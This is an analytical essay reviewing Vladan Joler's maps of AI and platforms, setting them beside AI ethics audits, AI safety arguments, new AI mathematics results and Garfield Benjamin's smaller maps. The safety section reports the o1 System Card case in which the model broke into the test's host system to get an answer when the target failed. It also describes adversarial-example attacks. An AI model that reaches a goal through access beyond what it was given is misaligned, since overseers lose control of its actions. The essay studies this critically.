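| Gravity and the black hole | The pull of a platform, which grows with its users and content. Past the "point of no return", leaving costs the user too much. |
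| The cave | A personal feed. Plato's prisoners knew the world only from shadows on a wall, and here algorithms and moderators choose the shadows. |
| The "Platopticon" | Millions of caves around one prison watchtower, which projects each feed and records how the user reacts. |
| The "dividual" | A person broken up into data points, an idea from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. |
| Lenses and filters | Lenses are the algorithms that rank content. Filters are a platform's rules about what people may post. |
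| Triangular trade | Today's supply chains, drawn beside the slave trade between Africa, the Americas and Europe. |

The cave is the most useful of these because it combines two processes that people usually discuss separately, the feed entertaining the user and the user's reactions becoming data for the next feed. Joler adds that the prisoner enjoys the cave and doesn't want to leave, which explains how a surveillance system can run without force.

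The gravity metaphor works less well. A black hole has a sharp boundary that nothing can recross, but people do leave social networks, and how much they lose by leaving varies greatly. A freelancer who finds clients on a platform has much more to lose than a teenager whose friends have already moved elsewhere. Joler recognises some of this when he calls opting out a privilege, but then treats non-participation as essentially a myth, without evidence of how many people have tried it.

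Joler's claim that the transatlantic slave trade evolved into today's planetary factory needs more support than he gives it. He quotes a historian on how closely slavery tied together merchants, planters and manufacturers in the late 17th century. This supports his account of the earlier system, but it doesn't show that the later one grew out of it.

Joler also uses the word "labour" very broadly. Since sensors can turn breathing, sleep or body temperature into data, he suggests that merely existing can count as work. He also includes the labour of prehistoric plants, whose remains now burn as fuel for data centres. The plant example strikingly conveys how long fossil fuels took to form. But if sleeping is labour in the same sense as mining cobalt, the word no longer helps to decide who should be paid, or by whom.

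### AI ethics and the case for audits

People who work on AI ethics see AI's present harms, such as bias, opacity and a lack of accountability, as the central problem. The Nooscope diagram is close to this view, since much of it is a catalogue of biases. The disagreement is about remedies. Much AI ethics work tries to open up the model by auditing it for unfair results or getting it to explain its decisions. Joler's guide to *New Extractivism*, like the Echo essay, treats the supply chain as a black box as well as the model. On this view, a bank could explain every loan decision its software makes while most of the system's harms remained hidden.

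In a June 2023 talk, Joler treated technical investigation as "just one dimension" and legal investigation as another, according to notes in PublicSpaces' *Session*. By 2026 he had become more pessimistic. Moreschi reports that in São Paulo that February, Joler called algorithmic transparency a "fantasy" he had once believed in. He compared it to seeing a few trees and trying to draw the whole forest.

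That is a fair description of what happened with the Facebook map, but most audits don't try to map a whole system. An auditor who wants to know whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women needs a set of photographs and the system's answers, but not its source code or supply chain. Pasquinelli and Joler recommend learning about AI by trying to break it. One of their examples is a doctored picture of a turtle that a neural network classified as a rifle. They also quote research showing that a picture that causes one model to make a mistake often causes others to make mistakes too, even when those have a different design or training data. An outsider can therefore use an open model to look for weaknesses in a closed one.

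Disclosure has also had results. In 2019 the artist Adam Harvey revealed, without explaining how any algorithm worked, that training datasets for face recognition contained people's photographs used without their consent. Stanford University, Duke University and Microsoft then withdrew their datasets. Explanations of individual decisions matter too. Pasquinelli and Joler cite a European Trade Union Institute paper that lists a right to such explanations among the protections workers need. Someone who loses a job because of a software rating needs to know what the rating was based on in order to appeal, and a map of the world's lithium mines would not show that.

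Audits have limits. Withdrawing a dataset doesn't delete the copies other people have made, and a company can refuse access or change its system the day after the audit. Auditors can also end up checking only what a company lets them check. But the limits depend partly on what auditors choose to examine. *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI* (2025) proposes assessing global inequalities of power as well as the model. If full transparency about one company's algorithms is unrealistic, full transparency about its suppliers is even less realistic, so Joler's argument is a reason to ask narrower questions about both.

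### AI safety and the instrument thesis

Joler doesn't appear to have commented publicly on AI safety or the risk of human extinction, so a comparison must rely on the works. People who take the AI safety view see the central problem as AI systems that their makers cannot predict, correct or control. They often use the language that Pasquinelli and Joler criticise. For example, the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with the safety researcher Nate Soares, introduces the subject by describing "alien drives" that emerge from training and systems that people have "grown" rather than "crafted".

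The two sides agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. When safety researchers say AI is "grown", they mean that engineers set up a process that adjusts the parameters automatically, rather than choosing them directly. The Nooscope essay describes training the same way. Pasquinelli and Joler also accept that deep networks are hard to interpret. They compare AI to the steam engine before thermodynamics, and write that no theory of learning explains why neural networks "work so well and how they fail so badly". They conclude that opacity is normal in a young technology and that there is nothing occult about it. A safety researcher could accept all of this and still be alarmed, because a technology can be dangerous without being occult, as boiler explosions showed.

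The strongest safety argument is about what an AI system does, and doesn't require the system to have a mind. A statistical model that can make plans, write software and act on a computer network can do damage there, whether or not it understands anything. Calling the model an instrument doesn't rule out this danger, because instruments don't always do what their owners want.

In his solo work *New Extractivism*, Joler writes that platforms carefully design the shape of their algorithmic lenses to suit their financial interests and political aims. The Nooscope's lenses, by contrast, have flaws that nobody planned. Safety researchers go further than the Nooscope essay and doubt that companies could get the design right even if they tried. Luisa Rodriguez introduces her 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, by saying that nobody knows how to specify the values of future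 AI systems.

In another interview on Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre distinguishes alignment from control. Parents are aligned with their children, in that they want them to be safe, but they aren't under their children's control. Employees may disagree with a chief executive about almost everything and still follow orders. Joler's maps mostly describe a third situation, in which the algorithm serves the company well and the company's aims are the problem. Better technical control would not help the users in his caves, and might make the lenses more effective.

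The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) reports a small case of the problem that the maps leave out. When OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its o1-preview model, a bug kept the target of one exercise from starting. The model found a way into the system running the test and got the answer from there. The optical comparison treats AI as something people look through, like a telescope. If the lens is bad, the astronomer sees a false picture, and any harm comes from what the astronomer does next. The comparison doesn't cover cases like this one, in which the system itself acted in a way nobody had planned.

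Defenders of the instrument thesis can rightly reply that OpenAI built the model, set up the test and, by its own account, had misconfigured the system that the model got into. Describing the episode as the act of an alien mind leaves out the company's mistake.

This reply is right about responsibility, but it doesn't solve the technical problem. A court can make a company pay for harm its AI has done, but the company may still not know how to prevent that harm next time. Liability does give companies a reason to delay releasing a system until they can. So the instrument thesis is more convincing as a rule about whom to blame than as a prediction of how AI systems will behave.

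### New mathematics and the limits of training data

Pasquinelli and Joler's second claim, which people can now test, is that machine learning has a built-in difficulty with anything new. A classifier can't recognise an object unlike any in its training data, such as an unfamiliar obstacle on the road. They call this the "undetection of the new". A model that generates text or pictures has a matching fault, which they call the "regeneration of the old". It can pick up styles from its training data and improvise at random within them, but it can't go beyond the limits of that data.

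AI systems have since produced new mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers in 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, as Fawzi, Balog, Huang and colleagues describe in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). Another DeepMind system, FunSearch, uses a language model to write programs and a separate program to score them. It worked on the cap set problem, which is to pick as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, where the largest known had 496, according to Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

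If "the boundaries of the training data" means anything a critic could have tested in 2020, AI has crossed them. One could still defend the claim by saying that these results were implicit in existing mathematics, but in that sense every theorem is implicit in its axioms, and human mathematicians don't go beyond their training either.

The claim is more convincing outside mathematics. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can often check it, so a system can try many unusual ideas and keep the one that works. A police force has no comparable way to check whether its software has misread a new kind of behaviour as a crime. Pasquinelli and Joler were also writing mainly about image classifiers and generators, and a classifier that must assign every picture to one of a fixed list of categories still has none for something new.

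FunSearch's result also counts against a remark Joler made in São Paulo. Moreschi quotes him, with omissions, as saying that in AI "truth becomes statistical" and that AI is "a kind of populist technology". Joler seems to mean that a model returns whatever is most common in its data. That is a reasonable worry when a chatbot answers a historical or political question. But FunSearch's cap set can't have been the most common answer in the model's data, since nobody had found one that large before. A computer can also check that the set is valid, meaning that no three of its points lie on a line.

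The essay's point about hidden people applies fairly well to mathematics, however. People wrote the program that scored FunSearch's attempts, and its language model learnt from code that other people wrote. Crediting the discovery to FunSearch alone leaves all of them out. One can object to that and still accept that the system found the cap set.

### Power, secrecy and chips

Joler and AI safety advocates both worry about concentrated power. In *new extractivism*, the definition Joler shares with Crawford ends with a "very thin social layer" of wealth and power under a few global companies. The safety advocate Malo Bourgon, also on Clearer Thinking, says the power of whoever controlled a superintelligent system is a concern separate from extinction. They differ mainly in timing. Joler thinks power has already been concentrated through data, labour and raw materials, whereas Bourgon is thinking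 of a company that obtains a system far more powerful than today's AI.

Joler and AI safety researchers also both have reason to dislike corporate secrecy. Joler draws the walls of his caves as layers of closed code and hardware protected by trade secrets, patents and copyright. The same secrecy obstructs a safety researcher who wants to know what an AI agent did and why, because the company owns the records.

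Joler's maps could be most useful to people worried about AI safety for what they show about hardware. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* raises a common objection to controls on AI with the safety researcher David Krueger. The objection is that AI systems are at bottom "code and information", so restricting them would go against the spirit of free speech. Joler's maps show that the code depends on chips, factories and power supplies, all of which governments already regulate. In Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019), Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on AI risk, considered limits on large concentrations of computing power.

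A regulator would need more than the maps provide, though. To control chips, a government has to know which steps only a few companies can carry out, and the maps use the same kind of line for a scarce supplier as for a common one. Merion West's article raises a harder objection, that heavy regulation lets the best-connected firms gather more power. A licence for large data centres could easily have that effect, since the biggest companies would find it easiest to get one. Anyone who shares Joler's worry about a few global companies would have to take that objection seriously, even if the licence made AI safer.

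Data centres have also drawn public opposition, and people can object to AI by opposing them without agreeing on whether it is an instrument or an alien mind. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun describes "AI populists" in the United States, who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. They have mostly protested and voted against data centres, though a few people have turned to violence, including an attack on the home of a politician who had backed one.

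## Calculating Empires and the criticism of the maps' size and legibility

Joler's maps of Facebook and the Echo describe technology as it was when he drew them, while Crawford and Joler's *Calculating Empires* (2023) traces how technology and power developed together over five centuries. The white-on-black diagram is about 3 metres high and 24 metres long. In Engelberg Center Live!'s podcast *Calculating Empires*, from the year the work opened, Joler says the two worked on it for four years. They began in earnest around the start of the pandemic, and Crawford recalls that lockdown made it possible to spend a whole month on the 1750s.

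### Five centuries on two walls

Time runs upward from 1500 to the present. Systems run from left to right, and the online version by Crawford and Joler lists 32 of them. Nine belong to a map of communication and computation, which starts with communication devices and passes through cables, archives, training datasets and algorithms to computer hardware. Joler told Gryllus that this half follows the backbone of the Echo map. The other 23 make up a map of control and classification, which starts with timekeeping and education and ends with military systems. Visitors can follow a system's history by looking up, and see what else was happening in the same period by walking along the wall.

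Crawford says in the podcast that the project grew out of frustration with public discussion of AI, which presents it as new and almost beyond understanding. Joler similarly complains that histories of AI often cover only the last fifty years. They chose 1500 as the starting point because European powers were beginning to sail further and seize land, and printing was spreading. Crawford says people were already complaining then that there were more books than anyone could read in a lifetime.

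One strand of the map follows attempts to read people from their faces and bodies. Joler says it affected him strongly, and he describes it as a history of wrong ideas that people are now building into AI. The first exhibition, in Milan, included objects that illustrate this history, which Crawford and Joler list in the leaflet.

| Date | Object on show in Milan | What its makers wanted to find out |
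| --- | --- | --- |
| 1853 | James Redfield's book on resemblances between people and animals | A person's character, from the face |
| 1889 | Cesare Lombroso's *L'uomo delinquente* ("The delinquent man") | Who is a born criminal, from the body |
| 1900 | A French police card using Alphonse Bertillon's system of body measurements | Whether the police had arrested the same person before |
| About 1975 | A polygraph | Whether someone is lying, from signs such as pulse and breathing |
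| 2018 and 2023 | Two Amazon patents | A speaker's emotions, from the voice |

Emotion recognition looks much less futuristic at the end of this sequence, but the strand combines two different ideas. Lombroso wrongly believed that a body reveals what a person is like, while Bertillon believed, largely correctly, that measurements could tell one person from another. Face recognition also tells people apart, using far more measurements. "Wrong ideas" is therefore a good description of the history behind emotion recognition, but the case against police face recognition has to rest mainly on who is watching whom, which would remain an objection even if the software never made a mistake.

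Crawford calls the map a collection of rhymes. For example, it shows museums starting to collect objects from Indigenous communities in the late 1700s and early 1800s and, further up the same wall, technology companies collecting material to train AI. She sees in both the idea of taking from others to enrich oneself. But this resemblance doesn't show that one practice led to the other, and the work is subtitled a "genealogy". Crawford told Adonais (2025), in *From Cartography to Code*, that she and Joler use the word in Michel Foucault's sense, to mean lines of descent, rupture and confluence rather than a history driven by great men. That sense still includes descent, and to show descent a historian would have to name the people, laws or institutions that carried the practice from the museum to the AI company.

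*Calculating Empires* won the European Commission's 2024 prize for art that explores science and technology, according to Knowing Machines' *"Calculating Empires" Wins Grand Prize for Artistic Exploration* (2024). In May 2025 it won the Silver Lion for a promising participation at the Venice Architecture Biennale, where the jury praised it for making "visible the invisible both in space and in time", according to La Biennale di Venezia's *The awards of the Biennale Architettura 2025* (2025). Crawford and Joler also list showings from Tokyo to Johannesburg. The 2025 Biennale sold 298,000 tickets, according to La Biennale di Venezia's *The Biennale Architettura 2025 closes with 298,000 tickets sold* (2025), but that figure covers the whole exhibition and doesn't show how many people stopped at the map, or for how long.

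### Too much to read

Nobody is likely to read all of Calculating Empires. Crawford counts more than 40,000 "nodes, illustrations and stories", which would take 111 hours to read at ten seconds each. Time runs upward on the map, which fills the wall, so the AI systems of the 2020s are nearly three metres from the floor. Joler regards that as about the limit for someone reading while standing. He told Adonais that most people are obsessed with the "last centimetre of the map".

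Quaranta found the Milan exhibition overwhelming at first. He thought Crawford and Joler could have presented the material more linearly, as in the narrated film of *New Extractivism*, so that visitors could take some of it home. He then decided that the excess was deliberate, and that Crawford and Joler want to prepare people to deal with complexity rather than make it digestible. In their essay, they ask visitors to read slowly. Crawford told Adonais that "complexity is not a bug; it's a feature", since people who can't handle complexity will never address problems like climate change and AI.

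Joler sounds less sure that overload is a virtue. He told Adonais that he and Crawford struggled to keep the map readable and tried not to lose visitors. In the podcast he says they spent roughly the last six months removing information, which suggests he didn't think density was educational in itself.

The critic Rob Horning raised a similar doubt about another map of this kind, the *Cartography of Generative AI* by the collective Estampa. In *So-called well-meaning*, he found its text clarifying but its giant chart not all that useful. He suggested that this might be the point, because a confusing chart shows how confusing the industry is, and confusion helps companies avoid responsibility. Horning was writing about Estampa, not Joler, but one could defend any map in the genre this way. However, if the lesson is that the system is overwhelming, a visitor learns it within ten seconds, and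 the thousands of entries needn't be accurate or even legible. Slow reading is a better defence because it depends on the details being worth reading.

Neither Quaranta nor Crawford and Joler cite a study of what visitors learn from reading the map slowly. Crawford and Joler do collect some feedback. They put two large handmade books beside the map, with pencils, so that people can read the details up close and write their own additions. Crawford says they read the notes from Milan and that people "really took to it". But only visitors who stayed write in the books, and a useful study would also have to include those who left after two minutes. It could ask visitors to explain something on the map, such as where training data come from, and compare their answers with those of people who had spent the same time on a short essay. The idea that the map trains people to handle complexity is a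 reasonable but untested hope.

Joler also replies that nobody reads a geographical map village by village. People look for what they need, which depends on what they already know. This works for a visitor who arrives with a question, such as a teacher looking for the history of prisons. But someone using a road map usually knows where they are going, and the map usually has an index. The online version offers similar help, with a list of topics, an audio tour and a guide to reading the map. Even so, the blogger Doug Belshaw wrote in *Informatics of domination* that he is never sure what to do with so much information in one place, and that he was sharing the link in the hope that others would find a use for it.

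### Everything since 1500

Moreschi worries more about the map's ambition than its legibility. He thinks Joler's strength was precision, the close examination of a single device, whereas now "everything seems to matter". He asks whether trying to cover everything weakens the critical force of the details, and whether the grand scale has captivated Joler. He also cites the philosopher Donna Haraway, who criticised the "view from nowhere", meaning knowledge that hides whose perspective it comes from.

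Either side could cite Haraway. Crawford and Joler write that they are answering her call to map the "informatics of domination", and the Biennale that gave them the Silver Lion also gave her a Golden Lion for lifetime achievement. They have a good answer to the charge that the map claims a view from nowhere. Their essay describes the work as "necessarily partial, subjective, and drawn from our own positionality", and Crawford says in the podcast that the map is not neutral. She acknowledges that it leaves out revolts and resistance. They discussed how these could fill a whole different map, but decided that people first need to see what they are fighting against.

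Joler responded to the worry about scale in his interview with Gryllus, before Moreschi raised it. He said that anyone who reinterprets history in this way is bound to be "wrong" in some sense, and that the aim is to generate new ideas and theories. He compared the map to Zelda, a video game that players explore at their own pace.

This reply is a fair defence of the map's omissions, because a history of 500 years has to leave out nearly everything. But a wish to generate ideas doesn't excuse a false date or a misattributed invention. Moreschi's point about precision applies most strongly to such errors, because hardly anyone will check 40,000 entries, whereas a critic can work through the earlier map of a single smart speaker and its essay and find the mistakes.

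How Crawford and Joler chose the entries matters more than the occasional mistake. Crawford says the map makes an argument, that empires have "always used technology to centralize power". Joler says in the same conversation that they aren't offering a meaning of history, only a toolbox from which others can draw conclusions. If the map makes an argument, it needs evidence that could have contradicted it. People who set out to map empire will find centralised power in every century because they are looking for it. Printing, for example, helped states to govern, but it also helped religious dissenters spread their ideas faster than the authorities could suppress them. The map can support a weaker claim, that rulers and companies have repeatedly used new technology to gain control and that AI is a recent case, which is worth knowing for people who think of AI as having no history.

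Joler himself is gloomier. He says in the podcast that today's problems are too deeply rooted for a political decision to fix easily, and that people need to change their core values. The format may have encouraged this view, since any single decision looks small on a wall that traces everything back several centuries.

### Maps as tools of domination

Quaranta's other criticism would apply to a map of any size. He writes that the first cartographers were colonialists and that to know a territory is to control it. Surveying turned open and unknown land into measured space that an empire could hold, so Crawford and Joler are criticising empire with one of its own tools.

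Crawford and Joler are aware of the problem. Part of the map covers mapping and architecture as systems of control. Its examples include Haussmann's redesign of Paris, which Crawford describes as a form of riot control, and the spikes that stop homeless people from resting on benches. Joler deliberately uses the tools of power in his counter-maps, and he told Adonais that he sees the irony in attacking classification with a work that classifies everything. According to Quaranta, they hand power back to viewers by letting them choose their own route, with no fixed entrance or exit.

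Visitors' freedom of movement only weakly distinguishes Calculating Empires from a colonial map, since they can choose where to walk but not what is on the wall, and a colonial officer could also start reading a map from any corner. A stronger difference is the power each kind of map gives its makers. Surveys of conquered land helped armies decide where to march and treasuries decide whom to tax, while a map of Amazon gives Joler no power over the company. He and Crawford do have the power to describe other people. The Indigenous communities whose belongings ended up in museums appear on the map under headings that the two researchers chose.

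The books for visitors' notes give visitors some of that power. Joler said in 2023 that each new version would include responses to the one before. But Crawford and Joler still decide what to add, and the additions Crawford mentions in Venice concern the location, such as the Arsenale, the former naval shipyard where the map was shown. Powerhouse's *Calculating Empires Wins Silver Lion at 2025 Venice Biennale* (2025) likewise describes each version as an adaptation to its location. Volunteers had a more direct role in Thousands of Cameras, where they supplied the points on the map.

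### Benjamin's smaller maps

In *Centring the Margins* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Garfield Benjamin proposes a way of mapping AI that avoids some of these problems. Benjamin credits Crawford and Joler with showing the material reach of technology and the harm that follows from it, but begins with the people a system affects. Benjamin puts those people in the middle of a circular map, with the most marginalised closest to the centre. Around them are the technical parts, then the people whose work makes or runs the system, and finally the people, institutions and ideas that influence it. The circle also has four sectors for different kinds of power, from everyday encounters to the structure of society.

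Each map has a stated purpose, which determines what it leaves out. For instance, a map for a policy debate about inequality might omit environmental damage. Benjamin also marks gaps in knowledge, points where someone could intervene, and links that are missing or don't work, none of which Joler's Facebook map marked.

One of Benjamin's examples is the algorithm used in 2020 to grade A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. The pandemic had stopped the exams, so teachers assessed their students instead, and ministers feared that the grades would be too generous. They had the exam regulator, Ofqual, design the algorithm to adjust the grades. It ranked the students at each school by their teachers' assessments, then based each student's grade on the average result of students who had held the same rank at that school in earlier years. An excellent student at a school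 with poor past results could therefore get a mediocre grade.

Students are at the centre of the map, which shows about 39% of grades lowered and 2% raised. The technical parts are simple, with an algorithm that takes past grades and teachers' predictions as inputs. The map also includes Ofqual, the education secretary, the prime minister and the fear of grade inflation. It separates private schools from schools in deprived areas because a school's history strongly influenced its students' results.

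Benjamin made this map to show how people got the algorithm withdrawn, so resistance has a prominent place on it. Students protested, the press reported individual cases, and the campaign groups Foxglove and the Good Law Project brought legal challenges. The government relented, and each student received the higher of the algorithm's grade and the teacher's.

On a map of five centuries, this episode would be one more case of officials sorting people into categories. Benjamin's map has about 40 items, roughly a thousandth of Crawford's count for *Calculating Empires*, and a reader can see who made the decision and who pressured them. The episode also counts against Joler's pessimism about political decisions, because one of them solved the students' immediate problem. Joler could fairly reply that the decision did nothing about the inequality between schools, which the algorithm had copied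 from past results.

A stated purpose also has drawbacks. A mapmaker who knows in advance what matters will miss unexpected connections, which Joler's large maps are good at revealing. Someone who started from Alexa's effect on its users would not have arrived at a cobalt mine. The Ofqual map also can't show whether the protests, the lawsuits or the press coverage did most to change the government's decision.

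Benjamin admits that an overfilled map becomes illegible, and that a map of a very secretive system may have more holes than points. Another example, Benjamin's map of an algorithm used by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, comes close to the latter. The algorithm flags possible fraud in applications for advances on a welfare benefit. A heavily redacted answer to a freedom of information request revealed that the system was biased but not against whom, so the map labels the affected groups, who should be at its centre, as "unknown".
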